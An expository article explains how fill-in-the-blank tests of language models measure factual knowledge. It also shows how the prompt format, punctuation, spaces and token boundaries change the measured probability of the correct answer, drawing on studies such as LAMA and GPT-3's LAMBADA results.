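# Fill-in-the-blank tests of language models: why the probability of a correct answer depends on the format

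## What a fill-in-the-blank test measures

A fill-in-the-blank test gives a language model a text with one piece missing and measures how strongly the model predicts that piece. Researchers use these tests mainly to find out which facts a model has learned from its training text. The tests take little effort to run, because the score is a probability that the model computes anyway and nobody has to grade an answer. The score also depends on how the tester words the request and where in the text the tester looks for the answer, so a model can score badly on a fact in one wording and still state it correctly in another.

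Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked models for it in several ways, including these:

- an unfinished sentence, "The capital city of France is";
- a sentence with a written blank, "The capital city of France is ___.", under an instruction to complete the missing word;
- a question, "What is the capital city of France?";
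- a multiple-choice item, which adds the numbered choices Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia to the question.

Each of these is a *format*, a way of asking for a fact. The *reference answer*, or gold string, is the exact text that the tester counts as correct. It is "Paris" for the unfinished sentence, the blank and the question. For the multiple-choice item it is the label "1)", so that item also tests whether the model can match an answer to its label.

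### Tokens, likelihood and loss

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after "The capital city of France is" a model assigns 0.80 to "Paris", 0.06 to "the" and 0.04 to "located", and spreads the remaining 0.10 over tens of thousands of other tokens. If the reference answer is "Paris", its *likelihood* is 0.80.

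Text that looks the same on the page can reach a model as different tokens. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) give the example of the word "tokens", which can enter a model whole or as "to", "k" and "ens"; the model represents the two versions by entirely different vectors. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note that most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as separate tokens. A tester who looks up the probability of "Paris" without its leading space may therefore get the probability of a token that the model would hardly ever produce at that point.

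When the reference answer has several tokens, its likelihood is a product. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt *x* and the answer's earlier tokens:

P(answer | *x*) = P(a₁ | *x*) × P(a₂ | *x*, a₁) × P(a₃ | *x*, a₁, a₂) × …

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Brasília" into "Bras" and "ília". After a prompt about Brazil, the model gives "Bras" a probability of 0.60, and gives "ília" a probability of 0.95 after "Bras". The likelihood of the answer is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Since no factor exceeds 1, extra tokens cannot raise the product. A ten-token answer has a likelihood of only 0.35 even if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9.

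Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of an answer this way. The *negative log-likelihood*, or *loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood, measured in nats. A probability of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 nats, 0.10 gives 2.30, 0.01 gives 4.61 and 0.001 gives 6.91, so each tenfold fall in probability adds about 2.3 nats. The two tokens of "Brasília" contribute 0.51 and 0.05 nats, for a total loss of 0.56.

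Papers then report different quantities. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing facts about public figures from models, divides the loss by the number of tokens, which would give 0.28 for "Brasília". Elhelo and colleagues use only the probability of the first token, which is 0.60 in this example.

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the average loss per token. For "Brasília" it is e^0.28, or about 1.32. For a one-token answer it is 1 divided by the probability, so an answer with probability 0.01 has a perplexity of 100, the same as an even choice among 100 tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model reached a perplexity of 3.00 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That is a loss of 1.10 nats, or a typical probability of about one third for the right word.

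Loss rises as probability falls. A *loss spike* is a sharp rise in the loss on the reference answer, which means a sharp fall in that answer's probability. If "Paris" drops from 0.80 to 0.002 when the tester changes the format, its loss climbs from 0.22 to 6.21 nats. Because the loss is logarithmic, it also magnifies differences among small probabilities. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 nats, even though the probability drops by less than one percentage point and the model was already unlikely to give that answer.

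### Text before the gap and text after it

The blank on a printed worksheet can be anywhere in the sentence, and a reader uses the words on both sides of it. Only some language models can do the same. *Masked models* such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learn by predicting tokens that have been replaced with a placeholder, the mask token. They compute the probability of the missing token from the text before and after it. *Left-to-right models*, such as the GPT and Llama series, compute the probability of each token from only the text before it.

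*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) includes the test sentence "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", with "midfielder" as the reference answer. BERT can use the word "position" after the blank, and its five most probable answers are all football positions, with "midfielder" third. A left-to-right model can use only "Patrick Oboya plays in", which could just as well be followed by a country or a league.

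There are two ways to test a left-to-right model on a sentence with a gap in the middle. One is to reword the sentence so that the answer comes last. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, includes instructions for turning questions into statements that stop right before the answer, as in "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", where the answer is HBO. The other is to mark the gap in the prompt with a row of underscores and look for the answer later in the text.

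### Four scoring positions under one name

The *scoring position* is the point in the text at which the tester reads the probability of the reference answer. Four such positions are common.

| Scoring position | What the model receives | Where the tester reads the probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| At a mask token | The capital city of France is (mask token). | At the mask, with the full stop in view |
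| At the end of an unfinished sentence | The capital city of France is | After "is" |
| Directly after a written blank | The capital city of France is ___ | After the underscores |
| After an added cue | The capital city of France is ___. Answer: | After the colon |

The format changes the prediction problem. When the prompt ends in "is", the name of a city is an ordinary continuation. When it ends in a row of underscores, the underscores already fill the answer's place, so punctuation may be a more likely next token. Adding "Answer:" after the underscores makes an answer an ordinary continuation again.

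Researchers nevertheless use "fill-in-the-blank" and "cloze", an older word for a gap-filling test, for all four formats. Petroni and colleagues describe their cloze statements as "fill-in-the-blank" and read BERT's prediction at the mask. In *LMEnt*, a "cloze statement" is an unfinished sentence with no blank in it. The GPT-3 paper's "fill-in-the-blank format" puts underscores at the end of the sentence. Elhelo and colleagues include a written blank in their fill-in-the-blank prompt but read the probability after "Answer:". They use a separate name, completion, for an unfinished sentence with no blank.

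"Cloze" can also refer to a prompt with no gap. In the "completion/cloze formulation" of Gu and colleagues, a complete question is followed by "Answer:", and the tester scores the text of each answer choice separately. Qian and colleagues use the term in the same way. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) and *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) do too, with small variations in the prompt. In this usage, "cloze" is the opposite of lettered multiple choice and means that the tester scores each option without showing the model the others. Guang and colleagues put underscores in place of the answer in their "cloze" items, but they let the model write freely and measure how much of the reference answer appears in its text, so their scores involve no scoring position.

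Different versions of a single dataset can put the answer in different positions. LAMBADA began as plain passages without their last word. The GPT-3 researchers kept that form for prompts with no solved examples and added a written blank for prompts with solved examples. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the same two versions. The prompts in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) place a full stop and an arrow between the blank and the answer, while those in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) add a line with "Answer:". The format may affect accuracy considerably. GPT-3 predicted the right word in 76.2% of passages in the plain version, 72.5% with a blank and one solved example, and 86.4% with a blank and several. These figures cannot isolate the effect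 of the blank, because the number of examples changed too, but they suggest that GPT-3 needed several examples before the blank helped.

### From Taylor's cloze procedure to LAMA

Wilson Taylor introduced the *cloze procedure* in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is. He deleted words at random and asked readers to restore them; the more they restored, the more readable the text. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar pattern, such as a circle with a piece missing. In *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”*, a page of notes on the paper, Matuschak quotes Taylor distinguishing his method from the sentence-completion test. In a sentence-completion test, the examiner picks the words to delete, because the aim is to gauge a person's knowledge of specific points. By Taylor's definition, a test that removes "Paris" from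 a sentence about France is a sentence-completion test. People who run such tests on language models are measuring the model rather than the text.

Psycholinguists use "cloze" in yet another sense. In *Large-scale cloze evaluation…*, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) define a word's cloze probability as the share of people who supply it in a given context. They took 3,085 English sentences without their last word, each with at least 100 human responses, and compared the human shares with the probabilities from GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia. The models mostly gave the human responses too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. These are small, old models, and the gap may not be as large for current ones. But people had actually chosen the low-scoring words, so a model can give a good answer a low probability even at the end of a plain sentence.

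Testing a model's factual knowledge with gap-filling goes back largely to LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a probe that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. Its facts were triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation in their main collections, they wrote a template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object for the model to predict. The largest collection, T-REx, had 34,039 facts across 41 relations. The researchers used only single-token objects, because generating longer answers depends on extra settings that would have obscured the knowledge they wanted to measure. A larger vocabulary makes it harder for any one token to rank first, so they had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared.

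The main score was the share of facts for which the reference answer came first in that ranking. BERT-large, the strongest model in the study, ranked the reference answer first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, in the top ten for around 60%, and in the top hundred for around 80%.

Rank and probability can give quite different impressions of the same prediction. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence probabilities of about 0.17 each. Rome's was slightly higher, so the reference answer, Florence, counted as a miss. For "Hamburg Airport is named after", the reference answer "Hamburg" had a probability of only about 0.0006, a loss of 7.5 nats, but it ranked fourth among all candidates because the top one had no more than 0.0009. A difference in spelling could also make an answer count as a miss. For the name of an Australian politician's party,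 "Labour" ranked above the reference answer "Labor".

LAMA is based on the assumption that a model which ranks reference answers high has more factual knowledge. Petroni and colleagues knew that the template affects the result, and for some relations they found wordings that worked better or worse than the one they used. They concluded that the score is a lower bound on what a model knows. This is sound for failures, because a model that fails with one template may answer correctly with another. Correct answers are harder to interpret, because some of BERT's could be guesses based on which object is most common for the relation. A baseline that ignored the subject and always named the relation's most frequent object in the test data got 22.0% of T-REx right.

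A lower bound also doesn't explain why a score is low. If a left-to-right model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.002 after a written blank, it may never have learned the fact. Or it may put most of its probability on a full stop or another wording of the answer, but still produce "Paris" when asked directly. That would be a *format failure*, a low score caused by the format or the scoring position although the model can supply the fact in other formats. The tester can't tell from the 0.002 alone whether the fact is missing or the format failed, and needs other evidence to decide.

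## How punctuation takes probability from the answer

A low score for "Paris" may reflect a missing fact or a format failure, and a short piece of arithmetic separates the two.

### Answer mass and the two parts of the loss

Let A be the set of all strings that would count as an attempt at an answer, right or wrong. For the capital of France, A contains "Paris", "Lyon", "Rome" and so on, but no full stop, line break or "located". The *answer mass*, P(A), is the total probability of these strings at the scoring position. Since the reference answer g is itself in A, the definition of conditional probability gives

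P(g) = P(A) × P(g given A)

The second factor is the reference answer's share of the answer mass. A tester could estimate it by letting the model continue the prompt many times, discarding every continuation that is not an answer, and counting how often g turns up among the rest. Minus the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

loss on g = −ln P(A) − ln P(g given A)

The first term grows when the model predicts something other than an answer, which makes it a *format term*. The second grows when the model favours other answers, which makes it a *knowledge term*. The numbers in this table are invented:

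| Case | P(A) | P(g given A) | P(g) | Format term | Knowledge term | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer expected, fact known | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.211 |
| Format failure | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 3.912 | 0.105 | 4.017 |
| Missing fact | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 3.912 | 4.017 |

A tester cannot tell from a loss of 4.02 nats alone whether the format failed or the model lacks the fact, but changing the format can separate the two. In the second row, a prompt that raised the answer mass to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.21. In the third row, the loss would still be 3.91 even with an answer mass of 1.

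The identity holds only if the strings in A do not overlap, which is hard to ensure with tokens. In most tokenizers the space between two words belongs to the second word's token, so the token " car" does not show whether the word has ended. If a tokenizer splits "carpet" into "car" and "pet", the probability of "carpet" is part of the probability of "car". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) demonstrates the problem with an extreme case, in which the model is certain of a first token that begins with a space and then certain of a second one that does not. The one-token word and the two-token word each get a probability of 1, so the probabilities of all words sum to at least 2. The remedy is to include the end of the word in the score. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, multiply the word's probability by the probability that a space follows.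 *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) similarly counts the number "2" as an answer only if the text ends there, because "2" might otherwise be the start of "20".

A tester also has to decide what belongs in A, but nobody can list every way to attempt an answer. Researchers therefore add up the probabilities of a fixed list of acceptable tokens, which gives a lower bound on the answer mass. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* sums the probabilities of the valid answers among the five most probable tokens and excludes cases with a total below 0.90 from any analysis that needs the full distribution.

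A change in the prompt can raise the probability a model puts on the possible answers without a matching rise in accuracy. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) measured the total probability of the listed choices in multiple-choice tests, a narrower quantity than answer mass. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models put almost no probability on the choices when the prompt contained neither the question nor the choices. Showing the choices alone raised the total to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more points but accuracy by about 12. So the models used the list of choices mostly to identify the possible answers, and the question mostly to shift probability among them. Two of the six models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompt format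 that gave the choices the least total probability.

The names of the two terms are still approximate. The knowledge term also grows when the model spreads its probability over several wordings of the right answer, and the format term can grow because uncertainty about the fact shifts probability to a vaguer continuation, such as "a city in".

### What follows a written blank

A left-to-right model's prediction reflects what tended to follow similar text in its training data. Almost nobody writes "The capital city of France is ___ Paris", because the underscores already fill the answer's place.

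Text with underscores in it presumably comes mostly from worksheets, quizzes and forms, and these suggest more likely continuations:

- a full stop, because the sentence is complete;
- a line break, because the next exercise usually starts on a new line;
- more underscores, because blanks vary in length and nothing marks the third underscore as the last;
- a hint or a list of options in brackets, because many quizzes print them after the sentence.

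All of these compete with "Paris" for a total probability of 1. The cue "Answer:" removes most of the competition, because answer keys and solved exercises do put the answer right after it. Here is how the probability might be spread at the three positions, again with invented numbers:

| Next token or string | After "is" | After "___" | After "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.81 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
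| Other answers | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Full stop | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Line break | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| More underscores | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loss on "Paris" (nats) | 0.21 | 4.02 | 0.21 |

In all three columns "Paris" has 90% of the answer mass, so the model's knowledge of the capital of France is the same in each. The loss of 4.02 nats in this example comes from the probability that goes to the full stop, the line break and the extra underscores.

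The model may also give the answer a few tokens later. For example, it may put a full stop after the blank, start a new line, and write "Answer:" and then "Paris". A tester who measures the probability of "Paris" immediately after the blank records this as a failure.

Part of the confusion comes from how researchers print their examples. The project page *infilling by language modeling* describes ordinary language modelling as filling a single blank at the end of the text, with the example "She ate leftover pasta for ____". The underscores show readers where the prediction goes, but the model receives only "She ate leftover pasta for". If a tester copies the underscores into the prompt, the model predicts the token *after* the blank.

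Training can teach a left-to-right model to treat a blank as a request for the missing text. *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (2020) trains a model on ordinary texts in which blank markers replace some spans, and the missing spans appear after a separator at the end. The model sees the words on both sides of every gap before it fills any, and it learns that answers come after the separator. An ordinary model has not had this training, so the prompt has to make clear where the answer goes.

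### Evidence for the mechanism

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much probability left-to-right models put on punctuation directly after a written blank. The account above is an inference from how these models learn, and the evidence for it comes from related cases.

The closest measurement is in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). The researchers gave the model Olmo-3-7B math problems in a prompt whose last sentence had no full stop, and measured the probability of "Okay", a word the model often starts its response with. Directly after the prompt, "Okay" had an average probability of 0.000013 and an average rank of 542nd, while a paragraph break had a probability of 0.24. After the break, "Okay" ranked first on all 100 problems, with an average probability of 0.56. Its loss fell from about 11.25 nats before the break to 0.58 after it.

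The model's freely generated text fits these probabilities. In 2,000 responses to another set of problems, 28% began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", and none began directly with "Okay". The kind of break also mattered. After a single line break, the most common continuations were "Answer" (29%) and "Problem" (24%), and the latter looks like the start of the next exercise on a page. These figures do not apply to fill-in-the-blank tests, because "Okay" is an opening word rather than a fact and the prompts had no written blank. But they show that missing punctuation can add more than ten nats to the loss on a continuation the model is about to produce.

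The answer can also lose probability when the sentence is unfinished, because the model may continue it where the tester expects it to end. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022) gives examples from LAMBADA. One passage ends "I can make it there on my own," and the reference answer is the name Shane. The model's first choice was "but", a sensible word that starts a new clause. In another passage, the model produced "J" where the reference answer was "Joran". Restricting the predictions to whole words corrected the second passage and raised accuracy by 15 points overall. When the researchers also required the text to end after the word, the prediction for the first passage became "thanks", which is wrong but plausible as a last word.

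Cues have a large effect in multiple-choice tests. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) measured how often a model's most probable first token was a valid option label. The researchers then wrote the opening words of the model's reply so that a label was the natural next token. This raised both the share of valid first tokens and the accuracy, with gains of more than 60 points for models such as Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without those opening words, these models had often ranked some other token first, so a tester who scored only the first token would have marked them wrong even when they could answer correctly.

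Only loose comparisons exist for written blanks with a cue. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* includes prompts that show a short story with a word missing from its first sentence. Two of these prompts ended in "Answer:" and reached accuracies of 25.8% and 25.6%, while one that ended in "The missing word is" and an opening quotation mark reached 22.2%. The instructions also differed, so the cue may not explain the gap.

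With some prompts, the answer loses little probability to other tokens. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models to continue descriptions of chance events such as the roll of a die. Because a model might continue with "five" instead of "5", or with "on one of the faces", the researchers added up the probability of everything outside their list of valid tokens. The total was very low in all their settings. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) likewise reports that models trained to follow instructions put almost all their probability on the expected words. In both studies, the prompt stopped where the answer was a natural next token. The results suggest that a well-chosen scoring position can make the format term negligible, but they don't show what happens after underscores.

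Punctuation might also gain probability when a model is uncertain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of Pythia 410M, a small open model, with the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text, and found that less certain predictions were closer to those frequencies. They also found individual neurons that push predictions towards or away from these frequencies. Full stops, commas and line breaks are among the most common tokens in text, so an unusual prompt that leaves a model uncertain should shift some probability to them.

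Unexpectedly, one of these neurons lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones when it is more active, which brings the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. None of this work used written blanks, but it affects how to interpret the two-part identity. If uncertainty about a fact shifts probability to punctuation, missing knowledge can also lower the answer mass, so a large format term does not prove that the model knows the answer.

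### The full stop after BERT's mask

Masked models have a milder version of the same problem. The mask token marks the answer's place for the model to fill, so the answer does not have to follow a finished noun phrase. But the model still has to predict whether the mask stands for a whole answer or the first word of a longer phrase. If the text stops after the mask, the missing token might even be the full stop.

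Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, dealt with this when she tested BERT on sentences from experiments with human readers. The missing word always came last, as in "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", where people expect "served". She put a full stop and BERT's end-of-segment token after the mask to give BERT the best chance of predicting a single word rather than the start of a phrase.

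The full stop works because BERT reads the text after the gap. In "The capital city of France is (mask).", the word "located" no longer fits, because the sentence would end there. An article such as "the" fails for the same reason. The probability that these words would otherwise get can go to words that complete the sentence, including "Paris". Ettinger added the full stop as a precaution, and her study does not estimate its effect in nats.

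A full stop therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In BERT, a full stop after the gap indicates that the gap holds a complete answer, which raises the answer mass. A left-to-right model uses only the text before the scoring position. The full stop is then one of the possible next tokens, and any probability it gets is taken from the answer.

### People and models at the same gap

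People who take a cloze test know that they have to supply a word, but a model only continues the text, so it can give some probability to punctuation. The comparison with human answers shows that this lowers the probability of the answer even when the prompt has no underscores.

People most often completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" or "wasp". Jacobs and colleagues list Pythia-160M's top five tokens as "swarm", "bee", "new", "pest" and "h". "New" begins a longer phrase, and "h" may be the first piece of "hive". The model ranked the most common human response first for only 28% of the sentences in the full set.

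Larger models do better but still fall short of the human rates. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used the same sentences with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The largest model gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three out of four people supplied, so its loss on those words was 1.1 nats higher than it would be at a probability of 0.75. The match was reasonably good for words that hardly anyone or nearly everyone gave.

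Jacobs and Grobol then came close to isolating the knowledge term. They divided the model's probability for each human response by its total probability for all human responses to that sentence, so that only the relative probabilities of those responses mattered. Most of the shortfall remained, although the model may have slightly overestimated the words that almost everybody gave. Low answer mass therefore wasn't the whole explanation, and the model also distributed probability among plausible words differently from people in these sentences. This difference concerns expectations about ordinary sentences and is only weak evidence about factual knowledge.

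Human responses are not a perfect standard either. Nair and Oh compared how well human cloze responses and GPT-2's probabilities predict the time people take to read each word. GPT-2's probabilities predicted it better on four of six measures, and the other two showed no significant difference. One reason is that with 40 to 90 responses per gap, many reasonable words are never given. When Jacobs and Grobol find that a model gives too little probability to the most common responses, some of the missing probability may have gone to good words that nobody in the sample chose.

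### Spaces and token boundaries

A space at the end of the prompt can lower the probability of the correct answer as much as a full stop can. After "The capital city of France is", the expected token is " Paris", which includes the leading space. If the prompt already ends with a space, the model can produce the right text only with the token "Paris", which rarely or never followed a separate space in its training data.

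*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with a proverb. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98. Adding a space to the end of the prompt, which a human reader would hardly notice, lowers the probability of "one" to 0.0000005 and raises the loss from 0.02 to 14.5 nats. GPT-2's most probable continuation becomes "ills of the world are seen". Removing the space restores the proverb, so GPT-2 had learned it.

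Token boundaries in a prompt give the model evidence about what comes next. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "natural language processin", for which the obvious next letter is "g". A small Llama model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. In its training text, "processing" was always a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" are evidence that the word is *not* "processing". A space on its own at the end of a prompt is likewise evidence against every word whose token includes a leading space. Vieira and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem, and Xu and colleagues call it the partial token problem.

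Xu and colleagues measured how much worse models do when a prompt ends inside a token. They showed models a sentence, asked them to repeat it, and supplied the beginning of the repetition, stopping either at a token boundary or inside a token. Qwen3-32B continued Chinese sentences correctly in 94% of cases when the prompt ended at a token boundary, and in 15% when it ended inside a token. The log probability of the correct next token fell by about 7.5 nats on average. Since the answer was in the prompt, missing knowledge cannot explain the drop. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text.

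English prompts usually avoid the token-boundary problem if they end in a complete word with no space after it. The problem is more common in languages that do not put spaces between words. In Chinese, 14 to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. The problem could also become more common in English with tokenizers such as *SuperBPE* (2025), which allow a token to contain several words. Chat models avoid it because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply, but the tester still has to look up the right token. A reply normally starts without a space, so "Paris" is a more natural first token than " Paris".

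Punctuation can also merge into longer tokens. Xu and colleagues give an example from program code, where a closing bracket and a colon often form one token, so a model may fail to produce the colon after a prompt that ends in the bracket. Rows of underscores could be affected in the same way. If a tokenizer stores a longer row, or a row with a full stop, as a single token, then a prompt that ends in three underscores is evidence against the extra underscores or the full stop coming next. The probability of a full stop after a written blank may therefore depend on the tokenizer and on how many underscores the tester types. This too is an inference, but it is a good reason not to expect the same loss from every model.

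Testers can guard against most of these effects:

- Keep the space with the answer. The evaluation program lm-eval, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the string that it scores.
- Count every spelling of the answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* adds up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of models that interpret other models' internal states, takes the larger of the probabilities with and without a space. The sum is closer to the definition of answer mass, because the versions are separate ways to give the same answer.
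- Step back from the end of the prompt. *Token healing* removes the last token and lets the model choose a new one that starts with the removed text. It repairs the proverb, but it can fail if the original word extends over several tokens. Exact methods consider all the token sequences that could match the prompt. One of them restored the accuracy of Qwen3-32B to 100% in the repetition task.

The choice of token matters even if the tester only compares answers with each other. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions that ended in "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The space before the letter was either at the end of the prompt or part of the letter's token. Putting it in the letter's token improved every model's accuracy on MMLU, mostly by less than 3 points, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points on another test, HellaSwag. The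 order of the models also changed. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B on MMLU by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space in the letter's token.

The answer mass cancels out in such a comparison because it multiplies the probability of every letter equally. If adding the space changes accuracy, it must have changed the letters' shares of that mass, so removing the format term from a score does not remove every effect of the format.

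Gu and colleagues' standard addresses the same problem by putting a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the label " A" is the same token as the " A" after "Answer:". *Mind the Gap* found that the spaced letter works better as the answer even when the letters in the list have no space before them, which suggests that a natural continuation after the colon matters more than an exact match with the list.

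### How a few spikes dominate an average

Benchmarks usually report the average loss over all items, and a few format failures can distort it badly. Suppose a test has 100 items. The model has a loss of 0.2 nats on 95 of them, which is a probability of about 0.82, and a loss of 12 nats on the other five, which is a probability of about 0.000006. The average is

(95 × 0.2 + 5 × 12) / 100 = 0.79 nats

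The five spikes contribute 60 of the 79 nats. Without them the average would be 0.2. None of the 100 answers has a probability near 0.45, though a reader who sees only the average of 0.79 might think that is typical.

The average loss can also rank models in the wrong order. A second model with a loss of 0.5 nats on every item (a probability of about 0.61) would have a better average loss, although it gives the reference answer less probability on 95 of the 100 items. The first model would rank higher on median loss, 0.2 against 0.5, and on average *probability*, 0.78 against 0.61. But the five remaining items would have little effect on either of these measures, even if they tested facts that the model had never learned.

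The loss on a single item has no upper limit. If one prompt out of 100 ended in a stray space that added as much loss as the one in the GPT-2 proverb example, the average would rise by about 0.14 nats. Training minimises average loss, so it penalises large individual losses in the same way. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that spreads the model's probability more widely, which slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but limits it when the model is confidently wrong.

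## Experiments that ask for the same fact in several formats

If punctuation or an unexpected layout can lower an answer's probability, the same model should score differently on the same item when a tester changes only the prompt. Researchers have run many such comparisons, but they measured different things. Some recorded the probability of the reference answer, which depends on both answer mass and knowledge. Others checked which of a few candidates the model ranked first, which does not depend on the candidates' total probability. Others let the model write freely and graded the text, so an answer that came a few tokens late still counted.

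### A written blank on LAMBADA

The GPT-3 researchers made an early comparison in 2020 with the passages of LAMBADA. The missing last word depends on the whole passage, so the test is about reading rather than stored facts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives GPT-3's accuracy and perplexity, from which the loss follows:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
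| Plain passage, no examples | 76.2% | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Written blank, one example | 72.5% | 3.35 | 1.21 |
| Written blank, several examples | 86.4% | 1.92 | 0.65 |

The GPT-3 researchers introduced the blank because a model given an unfinished passage may keep going where the tester expects the passage to end. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by banning a list of common continuation words. The GPT-3 researchers instead gave the model solved examples, from which it could infer that the answer is exactly one word.

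In their format, the sentence ends in underscores and a full stop, followed by an arrow and then the answer. The full stop is already in the prompt when the model predicts the answer, and the arrow is a cue much like "Answer:". The figures do not include predictions made directly after the underscores.

All eight model sizes did worse with a blank and one example than with the plain passage. The researchers suggest this may be because models need several examples to recognise the pattern. GPT-3 did worse by only 0.11 nats on average, although that average could include a few much larger differences.

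With several examples in the prompt, the result depended on model size. The largest model gained 10 points over the plain passage, while the smallest, with 125 million parameters, lost almost 20. The smallest model had correctly predicted many of the same words from the plain passages, so its drop seems to come from the format rather than from an inability to use the passages.

GPT-3's gain is harder to interpret. Words that continue the sentence may have lost probability, which would raise the answer mass, or the model may have ranked the possible last words more accurately. The perplexity of the reference word can't distinguish between these effects. The examples might also have helped even without a blank.

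Instructions can also lower a model's accuracy at choosing a completion. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on many datasets that contributors had turned into prompts. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the best of four endings to a short text, T0's median accuracy across prompts with instructions was 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Without instructions, the median rose to 57.93%. Removing instructions made little difference on Winogrande, which can also be phrased as an unfinished sentence.

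T0's answer was the ending to which it gave the highest likelihood, so the 24-point gain on HellaSwag came from a better ranking of the endings. The instructions had caused T0 to give a wrong ending a higher likelihood than the right one.

### Changes of wording and changes of layout

Many experiments on prompts change the wording or layout without changing the format, for example from a question to a fill-in-the-blank sentence. A change of *wording* might replace "was born in" with "is a native of". A change of *layout* keeps the words but alters colons, spaces, line breaks or capital letters.

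LAMA had one handwritten template for each relation, and the early work on wording followed from it. Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for better templates in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* and published them as LPAQA. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) collected paraphrases of such templates as ParaRel and checked whether a model's top answer stayed the same. Both studies found that wording affects the model's answers. But they used masked models, where a mask token marks the answer's place in every paraphrase, so the results do not show what happens when the scoring position changes.

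The accuracy of left-to-right models also depends on the wording of the prompt. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper reached an accuracy of 58.8%. The other nine had a median accuracy of 52.96%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

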